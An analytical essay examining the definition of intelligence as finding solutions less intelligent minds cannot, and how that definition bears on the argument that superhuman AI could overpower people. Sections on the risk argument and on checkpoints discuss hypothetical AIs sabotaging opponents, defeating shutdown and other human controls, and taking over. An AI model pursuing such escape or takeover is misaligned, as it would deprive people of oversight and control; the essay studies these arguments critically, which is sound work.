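# Intelligence as the ability to find solutions that less intelligent minds cannot, and what that definition implies for AI risk

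## The definition, its rivals and the risk argument

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Shane Legg, an AI researcher and co-founder of DeepMind, collected 71 of them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, criticized the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He preferred the 18 from AI researchers, which were at least of some help in understanding minds unlike ours.

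Intelligence can be defined as a general ability to find solutions that less intelligent beings cannot, which this report calls the solution-finding definition. For example, people have found vaccines and crop rotation. Chimpanzees also fall ill and go hungry, but they have found neither and apparently never would.

The definition matters to the debate about AI risk because it implies that an AI as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond chimpanzees would have ways of achieving its goals that no person has thought of. Those would be hard to guard against. This argument seems to derive most of a case for alarm from a definition, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

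### The words of the definition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that generality comes in degrees in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. A variant of the first program to master the board game Go also set records at chess, and the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much something can learn, not how much it knows. A newcomer who memorises the way to the hardware store may drive there faster than one who studies a map of the town, but only the one who studied the map can cope with a new errand. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that human intelligence isn't universal, since no unaided person can play chess as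 well as the best programs. So "general" can't mean "able to do everything", and how much it does cover remains vague.

"Find" is easier to define, and the best treatment of it is in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed building a machine for "problems that are beyond the human intellect". Ashby pointed out that producing answers is trivial. An equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50, is one of 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. If the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation every cubic centimetre of air produces the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is selecting the right string from all the others. Choosing one item from N takes log₂N bits of selection, so a secretary who looks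 up one plumber among 50,000 telephone numbers makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

Blind search will also find solutions if it runs long enough, so Yudkowsky wants any definition of intelligence to account for the resources a mind uses. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, and he thinks human engineers with that much time and that many experiments would have far outdone it.

A solution is always a solution to some problem, so there must be a goal before the search can start. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal without judging the goal, and the solution-finding definition on its face covers only this. The word "solution" also doesn't limit a mind to the rules that people had in mind, and much of the danger described in arguments about AI comes from this lack of limits. In tic-tac-toe on paper, no mind can beat perfect play. But a superintelligence that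 badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage the other player, according to *Superintelligent*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment.

The definition is also circular as it stands, because it relies on the phrase "less intelligent", so the comparison has to be defined first. Mind A is more intelligent than mind B if, given the same time and materials, A can solve nearly every problem that B can, plus many problems, of many kinds, that B can't. This ranks people above chimpanzees without much trouble. It doesn't rank every pair, since A and B may each solve many problems that the other can't, and it doesn't measure how far apart two minds are. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he too might have to settle for a partial ordering of this kind.

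### Four meanings of "cannot discover"

The main difficulty with this definition is that "cannot" is ambiguous. Suppose nobody can unscrew the metal lid of a jam jar. Holding the lid under hot water would loosen it, because metal expands more than glass. There are four senses in which someone might be unable to discover this solution.

- They cannot find it in the time available. The toast is getting cold, they have tried a tea towel and a knife handle, and with a free afternoon they would have got round to heat.
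- They could never find it unaided. It doesn't occur to them that temperature has anything to do with lids, and they will go on gripping harder for the rest of their life. One demonstration cures this for good.
- They would not recognise it as a solution if someone showed it to them. They watch a friend carry the jar to the sink and turn on the tap, and suppose that the jar is getting a wash.
- They would not understand it even when someone explained it. A two-year-old can hear about metal and glass all morning and be none the wiser.

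Someone can lack one of these abilities and still have another. The person who thought the jar was being washed may understand the explanation in ten seconds. The two-year-old will never follow it, but can see that the lid is off. So failing to recognise a solution has to mean failing to recognise it in advance, from the plan alone. The distinction doesn't matter for a jam jar, but it does when an opponent's plan is aimed at you, because by the time you see that it worked, it is too late to stop it.

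Experts do sometimes fail in this way, and the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls one case in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, knew about the atomic bomb project and declared, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew roughly what the plan was, but he did not recognise it as a solution. Yet nothing suggests that the bomb's designers had a higher order of intelligence than Leahy. They knew some nuclear physics that he didn't. People can fail to recognise a solution because of ignorance as easily as because of lesser intelligence, and an observer can't always tell which is the cause.

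The four senses also call for different defences. More people and more time help when the only problem is a lack of time. A single warning is enough for people who would never have thought of the idea themselves. Inspecting an AI's plans before it acts helps little if the inspectors can't recognise what they are looking at, and asking it to explain itself helps little if they can't follow the answer. In a contest, even the mildest sense, needing more time, may be enough to decide the outcome, since a chess player who finds the right move after the game has still lost.

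### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper's abstract, however, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

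The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum came closest to the wording of the solution-finding definition, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) defines intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to observers, beforehand, like an immense search space. Their main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings. For one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for mass spectrometry to 1,284,792, and further chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then left exactly one. By Ashby's measure, the whole reduction is a selection of about 25 bits.

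Dendral looks like magic to anyone who doesn't know its rules. But those rules came from human chemists who solved such problems routinely, and Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded, "more cynically", that intelligence is "in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder". On their account, competence comes mainly from specific knowledge, and teaching can close a gap in knowledge. This seriously weakens the solution-finding definition, but Dendral worked where experts already had the rules, so it is poor evidence about problems that no expert can solve. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves thought that in unfamiliar situations a solver must fall back on more general knowledge and on analogies from distant fields, though they admitted to having less hard evidence for that part.

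The common term is now superintelligence. In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any mind whose cognitive performance is far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that Bostrom left much open, including how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. The definition sets a level of performance but doesn't specify whether people could have found the same solutions with more time. Speed superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three types, does what a human mind does but much faster, so its solutions may be out of people's reach only because they lack the time.

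### Three rival views

Some people define intelligence as success in reaching goals or, as Legg and Marcus Hutter put it, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this goal-achievement definition, only the result counts, whether or not anyone else could have found the means.

Others deny that "intelligence" names a single general ability. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject ranking all intelligent beings on one scale, and they expect even the most capable AI to occasionally fail at something obvious.

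Defenders of universality claim that human minds can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. If they are right, a machine might find a solution centuries before people would, but people could still understand any such solution with a patient enough explanation.

### The risk argument

In its plainest form the risk argument has four steps.

1. AI will come to exceed people in intelligence, probably by a wide margin.
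2. The more intelligent side can prevail over the less intelligent.
3. The AI's goals may conflict with ours.
4. So people could lose control of their future.

Writers divide the argument differently. *AGI safety from first principles*, a long report that updates the case for modern machine learning, calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The report includes a separate premise that the list above does not spell out, that the AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals. Müller and Cannon combine the first two steps into a single claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. For the conflict of goals, they cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

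The word "intelligence" plays a different role in each of the first three steps. In the first, it refers to a quantity that engineers are increasing. In the second, the dominance step, it refers to whatever wins conflicts. The third step uses the concept implicitly, since the orthogonality thesis requires an intelligence that can grow without improving the goals it serves. Müller and Cannon object that no single meaning fits all three steps.

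The dominance step is where a change of definition makes the most difference. Suppose intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and suppose that the range includes plenty of conflicts with people. Then the more intelligent side tends to prevail more or less by definition. That makes the step safe, but at a price, since nobody can now establish that AI will exceed people in intelligence without first establishing that it would win. A reader commenting on *AGI safety from first principles* objected to Legg's definition on these grounds, wanting the link between being smart and doing well to stay "an empirical hypothesis". The reader's example was a negotiator who can prove that they are too dim to cheat, and whom others trust for that reason. It would be odd to have to call that negotiator the smarter one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake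 of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), pushes the same thought to an absurd end: if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. (A defender can answer that Stalin succeeded in one environment, and that the definition covers a wide range of them.)

Under the solution-finding definition, the dominance step is a matter of evidence, because it depends on facts about the world that no definition settles. An AI might have options that people can't all imagine or search, a property that some writers call cognitive uncontainability, and still have no option good enough to win with. The usual analogy is chess. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AIs that steer the real world. But Stockfish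 starts every game with the same sixteen pieces as its opponent, while an AI in the real world may not start with equal resources. And when Yudkowsky and Soares say elsewhere that no human cleverness can stop Stockfish, they add in brackets "short of turning Stockfish off". Much of the dispute about the dominance step is about which exceptions of this kind would apply to a real-world AI. *AGI safety from first principles* ends by making the outcome depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use and how well people cooperate.

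The evidence is hard to collect because, as Nielsen observes, any route to catastrophe that someone can describe in detail today did not take superhuman intelligence to discover. Nobody can therefore give a sceptic a convincing example of a solution that humans could not discover. This explains the lack of examples but provides no other evidence for the argument.

Some definitions of intelligence also make the dominance step false. If intelligence is what IQ tests measure, or book-learning, then the more intelligent side often loses. Professors, for example, do not usually have power over generals. If intelligence has no single scale, there may be no "more intelligent side".

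Yudkowsky and Soares are impatient with disputes over the definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they remark that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. That is true, but predicting whether a forest will burn requires some knowledge of what burns. Their practice of tying the word to capabilities is more helpful than the analogy. They ask what happens when AI is superhuman at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. The dominance step then doesn't need the word "intelligence", because the question is whether an AI that outdid people at those things could beat them.

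## Intelligence as finding what others cannot find

The argument for the solution-finding definition starts from the difficulty of writing a character smarter than the author. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he attempted something of the kind, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, quotes Vinge's account. An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, or show other characters reacting with awe, but has to think of a brilliant plan before writing it down.

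### Predicting a stronger player

If you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Someone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability. Deep Blue's own programmers gave up the ability to predict all its moves when they built it to play better than they did.

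Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play, since nobody can surprise you with a better move in tic-tac-toe if you already know the best one. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof only rules out predicting every decision, so a person might still predict some of them. For example, a beginner can usually guess a grandmaster's move when the grandmaster can capture a queen for free. Yampolskiy accepts that some decisions are predictable, and that statistical guesses about a superintelligence could do better than chance.

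A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that a person could also predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper, though the reader conceded that this would take too long to be feasible. On that view, a chess program is unpredictable only because people lack the time, which is the mildest of the four senses of "cannot discover", and Vinge was presumably worried about a stronger one.

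A weaker player can't foresee a stronger player's moves but can be very confident about the result. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is possible only because you can't calculate where all the moves would lead. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it is probably better than the one you had in mind, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

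### Whether the word explains anything

XiXiDu, a LessWrong writer, argues in *The Futility of Intelligence* that people use "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. XiXiDu tests this by replacing the word with "magic", and thinks that "an AI will gain power through superhuman magic" is as informative as "an AI will gain power through superhuman intelligence". The solution-finding definition seems especially vulnerable to this objection. If intelligence is the ability to find solutions that others can't, then "it found the solution because it was intelligent" means that it found the solution because it was able to. Molière's doctor gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power".

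Yudkowsky had already given an answer in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move will guess the best move they can see, whichever of the two is to play. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change the weak player's predictions about moves, but it does lead them to predict that Kasparov will win, and a few games could show this to be wrong. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would be just as confident if your friend lived on the other side of town.

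In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader objected that coins behave this way too. Nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, but after many tosses the share of heads will be close to half, and a coin isn't intelligent. The reader is right that unpredictable steps and a predictable total aren't enough to show intelligence. But your friend, the driver, also adjusts when something gets in the way, taking another street if the police close one. If you ask for the railway station instead, your friend will get you there, again by turns you can't predict. By contrast, if you toss a thousand coins and somebody turns over 50 of the heads, the number of heads falls by 50 and nothing restores it. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* raised the similar case of a ball rolling downhill, which may get stuck before it reaches the lowest point.

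XiXiDu's readers defended the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or opponents that weren't trying. In the same way, saying that General Lee won battles through intelligence rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck.

Luck is hard to rule out afterwards, though. Another reader imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and concludes he must be a genius. One in sixteen generals of equal ability would have the same record. If genius and luck seemed equally likely beforehand, and a genius always wins, the chance that he is a genius is now about 94%. But even odds are generous. If only one general in a hundred is a genius, the four victories raise the chance to about 14%. So "it won because it was intelligent" is a weak claim after the event, and is much stronger if someone predicted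 the win on those grounds in advance.

To make it in advance, they need evidence. Kasparov had a long record against grandmasters, and your friend has presumably been to the airport before. No AI has a record of prevailing over humanity, so a prediction that one would has to rely on its performance at other things, and this assumes that intelligence is general enough for ability at those things to carry over. One of XiXiDu's readers argued that a dog would be a terrible military commander even if you read Clausewitz to it, and would be terrible at chess and mathematics too, and expected this pattern to continue above the human level. The reader with the four battles was less sure, and imagined a visitor with twice our working memory and a lifespan of 140 years, who might take over the world, or might flirt with radical politics, get arrested at a riot, and never be heard of again.

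### Options that the observer cannot see

Yudkowsky (2015) extends the chess argument from single moves to whole strategies in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board to a novice, because it may play in ways the novice would never think of. The same program is quite containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

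Much depends on whether a domain is what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls rich, meaning that more computing power keeps producing improvements on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich because people can explore all of it. Nor is a problem whose one good solution is like a peak surrounded by a flat valley, with nothing nearby to show the way. A safe with a four-digit code is like this. There are 9,999 wrong codes, they all fail in the same way, and a genius who can try them no faster than anyone else will on average take just as long. (The genius may think of trying the owner's birthday, but then the problem is partly about the owner, and Arbital counts human psychology as a rich domain.)

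An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than the observer. It may search a part of the space of possible solutions that people handle badly, and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence, since even RandomBlue, a chess program that picks its moves at random, would surprise people all the time.

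The related idea of efficiency is better evidence, because it requires that the surprising choices turn out well. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a mistake in its beliefs or actions that you can systematically predict. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. When it acts, you know of no better move than the one it makes. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur could beat the older one, and might notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player can find no such habits in the newer one, and can explain any of its moves only by saying that the move probably helps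 it win.

The stock market's estimates are close to efficient, at least relative to most people. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars by disagreeing with the market about Bank of America, but the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that this was one company among a huge number, and that almost nobody knows better than the market about most of them. Companies themselves are much less efficient. Arbital notes that a share price often jumps when a firm corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as a bad choice of chief executive.

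Efficiency also provides a quick reply to some stories about AI. Suppose someone predicts that an AI trying to maximize paperclips would follow plan X, and you can see that plan Y would make more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to you, it won't choose X unless Y has a flaw or X is better than it looks. This reply depends on the AI being efficient relative to you, which is a strong assumption.

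### Ranking minds by what they can solve

Efficiency and uncontainability together come close to a definition of "more intelligent". Let S(X) be the set of problems that mind X can solve with a fixed amount of time and other resources. Then A is more intelligent than B if S(A) contains everything in S(B) plus at least one more problem. Efficiency corresponds to solving everything that B can, and uncontainability to solving more. This definition is stricter than the earlier comparison, which allowed A to miss a few of the problems B can solve.

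Comparing sets also removes the circularity of the original wording. The comparison depends only on which problems each mind solves, and "less intelligent" is then shorthand for the result.

Suppose that A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves 2 and 4. A ranks above B because it solves everything B does and more. C can't be ranked against either of them, because it solves 4, which they can't, but not 1, which they both can. In nature, a bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can do the other's job. According to the LessWrong entry *General intelligence*, a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People therefore rank above the bee and the beaver at construction, but neither animal ranks above the other.

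Counting solved problems doesn't fix this, because the count depends on how someone has divided up the problems. A solves three, and B and C solve two each. But if problem 4 is playing chess, and someone lists ten openings as ten separate problems, C solves eleven and comes first.

The word "general" has to add a claim about how abilities are related. Every pair of minds can be ranked only if, in each pair, one mind can solve every problem the other can. This would happen if all problems had a single order of difficulty, and anyone who could solve a hard one could solve all the easier ones too. If problem 4 is the hardest, then C, who solved it, should also be able to solve 1 and 3. C would then rank above A, and A above B. A general ability makes this arrangement more likely because it improves performance on many different kinds of problem at once.

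In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on any sensible test, but whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may depend on whether they box or lift weights. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, and Alexander gives 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. A correlation of 0.72 means that each score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, which is enough to rank minds that are far apart but leaves many close pairs without an order. These test scores come from people, whose brains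 are all roughly alike, so they can't settle how abilities go together in machines. Alexander does note that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both parts of the test.

The risk argument requires comparing only AI with people, not every pair of minds, and it may not require even that. Suppose people are A and an AI is C. The AI can't solve problems 1 and 3, so it doesn't count as more intelligent, but it could still be dangerous if problem 4 is how to win a war. Danger could therefore arrive before any machine meets the definition. A reader commenting on Arbital's account of efficiency argued similarly that being smarter than people in every way is sufficient for many interesting consequences but necessary for almost none of them. I think the reader was right, and a reply on the same page conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

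The phrase "for a fixed amount of time and other resources" also leaves open which resources should be equal. The reader who proposed working through Deep Blue on paper also remarked that AlphaGo, the first program to master Go, trained on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. AlphaGo ranks above any human player when both have equal time at the board, but it might well rank below the human if both had played the same number of practice games. Neither comparison is the correct one, and nobody would make the resources equal in a real conflict. An AI that ranked below people on equal terms could still outperform them if it had far more time to think.

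### The air conditioner

An agent is strongly uncontainable, in Yudkowsky's terms, when it knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. The standard example is cooling a house. People in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of a room. But they wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the room unless someone ran the machine or explained it, because they didn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands.

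The example is weak evidence about intelligence because people in the eleventh and twenty-first centuries had the same brains. A child from the eleventh century who grew up in the twenty-first could become a refrigeration engineer. Most adults today would understand an unlabelled drawing of a compressor little better than their ancestors would. The two populations differ in accumulated knowledge, and if knowledge is one of the resources that a fair comparison holds equal, neither ranks above the other. The example shows that people can fail to recognise a working solution, but not that producing one takes a better mind, or that anyone would fail to understand it after a proper explanation.

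Defenders of the definition accept that the brains were the same and base their answer on that fact. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital that compares the tenth century with the twentieth and stresses that everyone involved was *Homo sapiens*. If knowledge alone can put one group so far ahead of another with the same brains, then a mind that was also better at acquiring knowledge should be able to get further ahead, and sooner. Whether the gap was called one of knowledge or of intelligence would matter little to the people left behind.

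This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on how fast an AI could make discoveries. In the centuries before air conditioning, people did a great deal of measuring, metalworking and failed experiments as well as thinking. If the thinking held them up, a much better thinker could open a similar gap quickly. If the experiments held them up, the gap would open more slowly, and people would have a chance to learn from the results as they came in.

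The same passage raises the question of why we should be the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. In some areas we have decent reasons for confidence. Chemists know the rules of their subject precisely, and the physics behind them, so they can be fairly sure that no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. Alchemists had no comparable grounds for ruling it out. The air conditioner example applies better to areas we understand less well, and Arbital's main candidate for such an area is human psychology.

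### When there may be no solution

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to sceptics who think people could stop a dangerous superintelligence at any of several checkpoints. The sceptics argue that people could decline to build it. If people did build it, it would need access to weapons, it would depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and they could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build it the most promising checkpoint, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger and cooperate in time. They reject the later checkpoints because they think sceptics "underestimate the capabilities of a superintelligence", and they quote Bostrom's definition. A mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains also exceeds them in planning and persuasion,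 so it would probably find a way past those checkpoints.

Swoboda and colleagues name some of the means an AI might use, such as trading on financial markets, so their argument depends on the definition heavily but not entirely. A LessWrong post, *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, relies on the definition more openly. The writer fears that a superintelligence would have the trait named in the title, and so would keep trying after failures, put whatever it could find to unusual uses, and come up with entirely new approaches. The post credits Yudkowsky with the argument that superintelligence must, in the limit, include this trait, because an AI without it would eventually get stuck and give up, and someone would later build another that didn't.

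Both arguments overlook the possibility that a problem has no solution. A better mind finds more of the solutions that exist, but its intelligence doesn't affect whether a solution exists. In chess, a king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king, because no arrangement of those pieces is checkmate, so even Stockfish can't do it against a beginner. Similarly, S(A) can grow only until it includes every problem that can be solved with the available resources. If getting past some checkpoint is not among those problems, more intelligence won't help. We can't use Bostrom's definition to determine whether it is, because the definition only compares a mind's performance with ours, and everyone does equally badly on an impossible task. The argument about getting stuck has the same fault, because it treats every failure as a shortcoming of the agent when sometimes no solution exists. AI Impacts,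 a research group, gives the example of chaotic systems, in which a little initial uncertainty makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence.

Even your confidence that the drive would get you to the airport relied on an assumption of this kind. You trusted your friend, but you also assumed that some road led there.

Defenders can reply that the real world offers many possible ways around a barrier, and that an AI would need only one that people had failed to block. Suppose there are 20 possible routes past a checkpoint, and each has a 5% chance of being workable. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one route works is about 64%. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the route. But the 64% figure depends heavily on independence. If all 20 routes need a large supply of electricity that people control, they may well all fail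 together.

Arbital's entry suggests that if an agent is strongly uncontainable, we may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well it could do. That is a reason not to feel safe merely because nobody can think of a way for an AI to win, but it is not a reason to expect the AI to win. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions they leave open.

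## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

The solution-finding definition needs a second mind for comparison. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a machine by itself, which ruled out IQ because it only places a person within a population. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The paper also briefly described a formula for intelligence, which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explained in much more detail.

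In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round and a player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the player should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The agent gets rewards instead of instructions because a machine may not understand language. People train cats with food for the same reason. Almost any task fits this pattern, since whoever designs the environment decides what earns the reward.

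"Success" here means expected success. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and gives you the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth round any sensible person will say yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because they measure how well an agent's way of choosing would do on average over many environments.

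### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight, and the simple ones count for more. The measure of simplicity is K, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a typical random string, no program is much shorter than the string itself. The agent's score is

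score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1, and the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, because a bit has two possible values.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as part of being intelligent, so they want agents that favor simple explanations to do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

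The complexity of an environment doesn't determine how hard it is to do well in. The rules of Go are short, yet people have spent many centuries getting better at it. A very complicated environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess counts for only a small part of the score and Deep Blue does poorly at almost everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. They are unsure how people would rank, and suggest that people may not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If not, a machine could outscore people without being much of a threat to anyone.

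### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a "reference machine", which for this purpose is much like a programming language. This choice can matter a lot. For example, suppose there are only three environments, with much lower values of K than real ones would have.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
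|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Card game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Market | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.225 for the maze and 0.025 for the card game, for a total of 0.250. B scores 0.125 for the maze, 0.075 for the card game and 0.031 for the market, for a total of 0.231, so A is more intelligent by this measure. B performs perfectly in the market, where A earns nothing, but this adds only 0.031 to B's total.

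If the same environments are described in a language that has commands for card games but none for mazes, the card game's K falls to 2 and the maze's rises to 3. A then scores 0.163 and B scores 0.244, so B counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine can change K only by a limited amount, because the new machine can always run an interpreter for the old one. No environment's K rises by more than the interpreter's length, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a test for machines beyond the human level, points out that this limit is as large as the interpreter. K is an exponent in the formula, so a shift of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, one bit each way was enough to reverse the ranking.

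In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the problem has no limit. They used AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives the simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. But on its own reference machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score.

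The choice of reference machine can make AIXI score near zero. One can design an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. A similar construction can bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close as you like to the top score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

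These reference machines are contrived, and the proof doesn't show that rankings would change much between ordinary programming languages. Legg and Hutter had expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. But nobody has found a natural reference machine that would settle the matter. One suggestion is to allow only machines with a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes using a language model as the reference. Language models learn from human writing, so what counts as simple would presumably tend to be what people often write about.

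A more modest approach is to choose the weights openly. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including both Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) to explain what they mean by superintelligence. They don't take the score literally, and they suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of human interest. They also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. Choosing the tasks and weights openly makes the measure more useful, but "more intelligent" then means "better at the tasks on our list", and anyone arguing about AI risk has to say whether winning a conflict with people is on the list.

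### Optimization power

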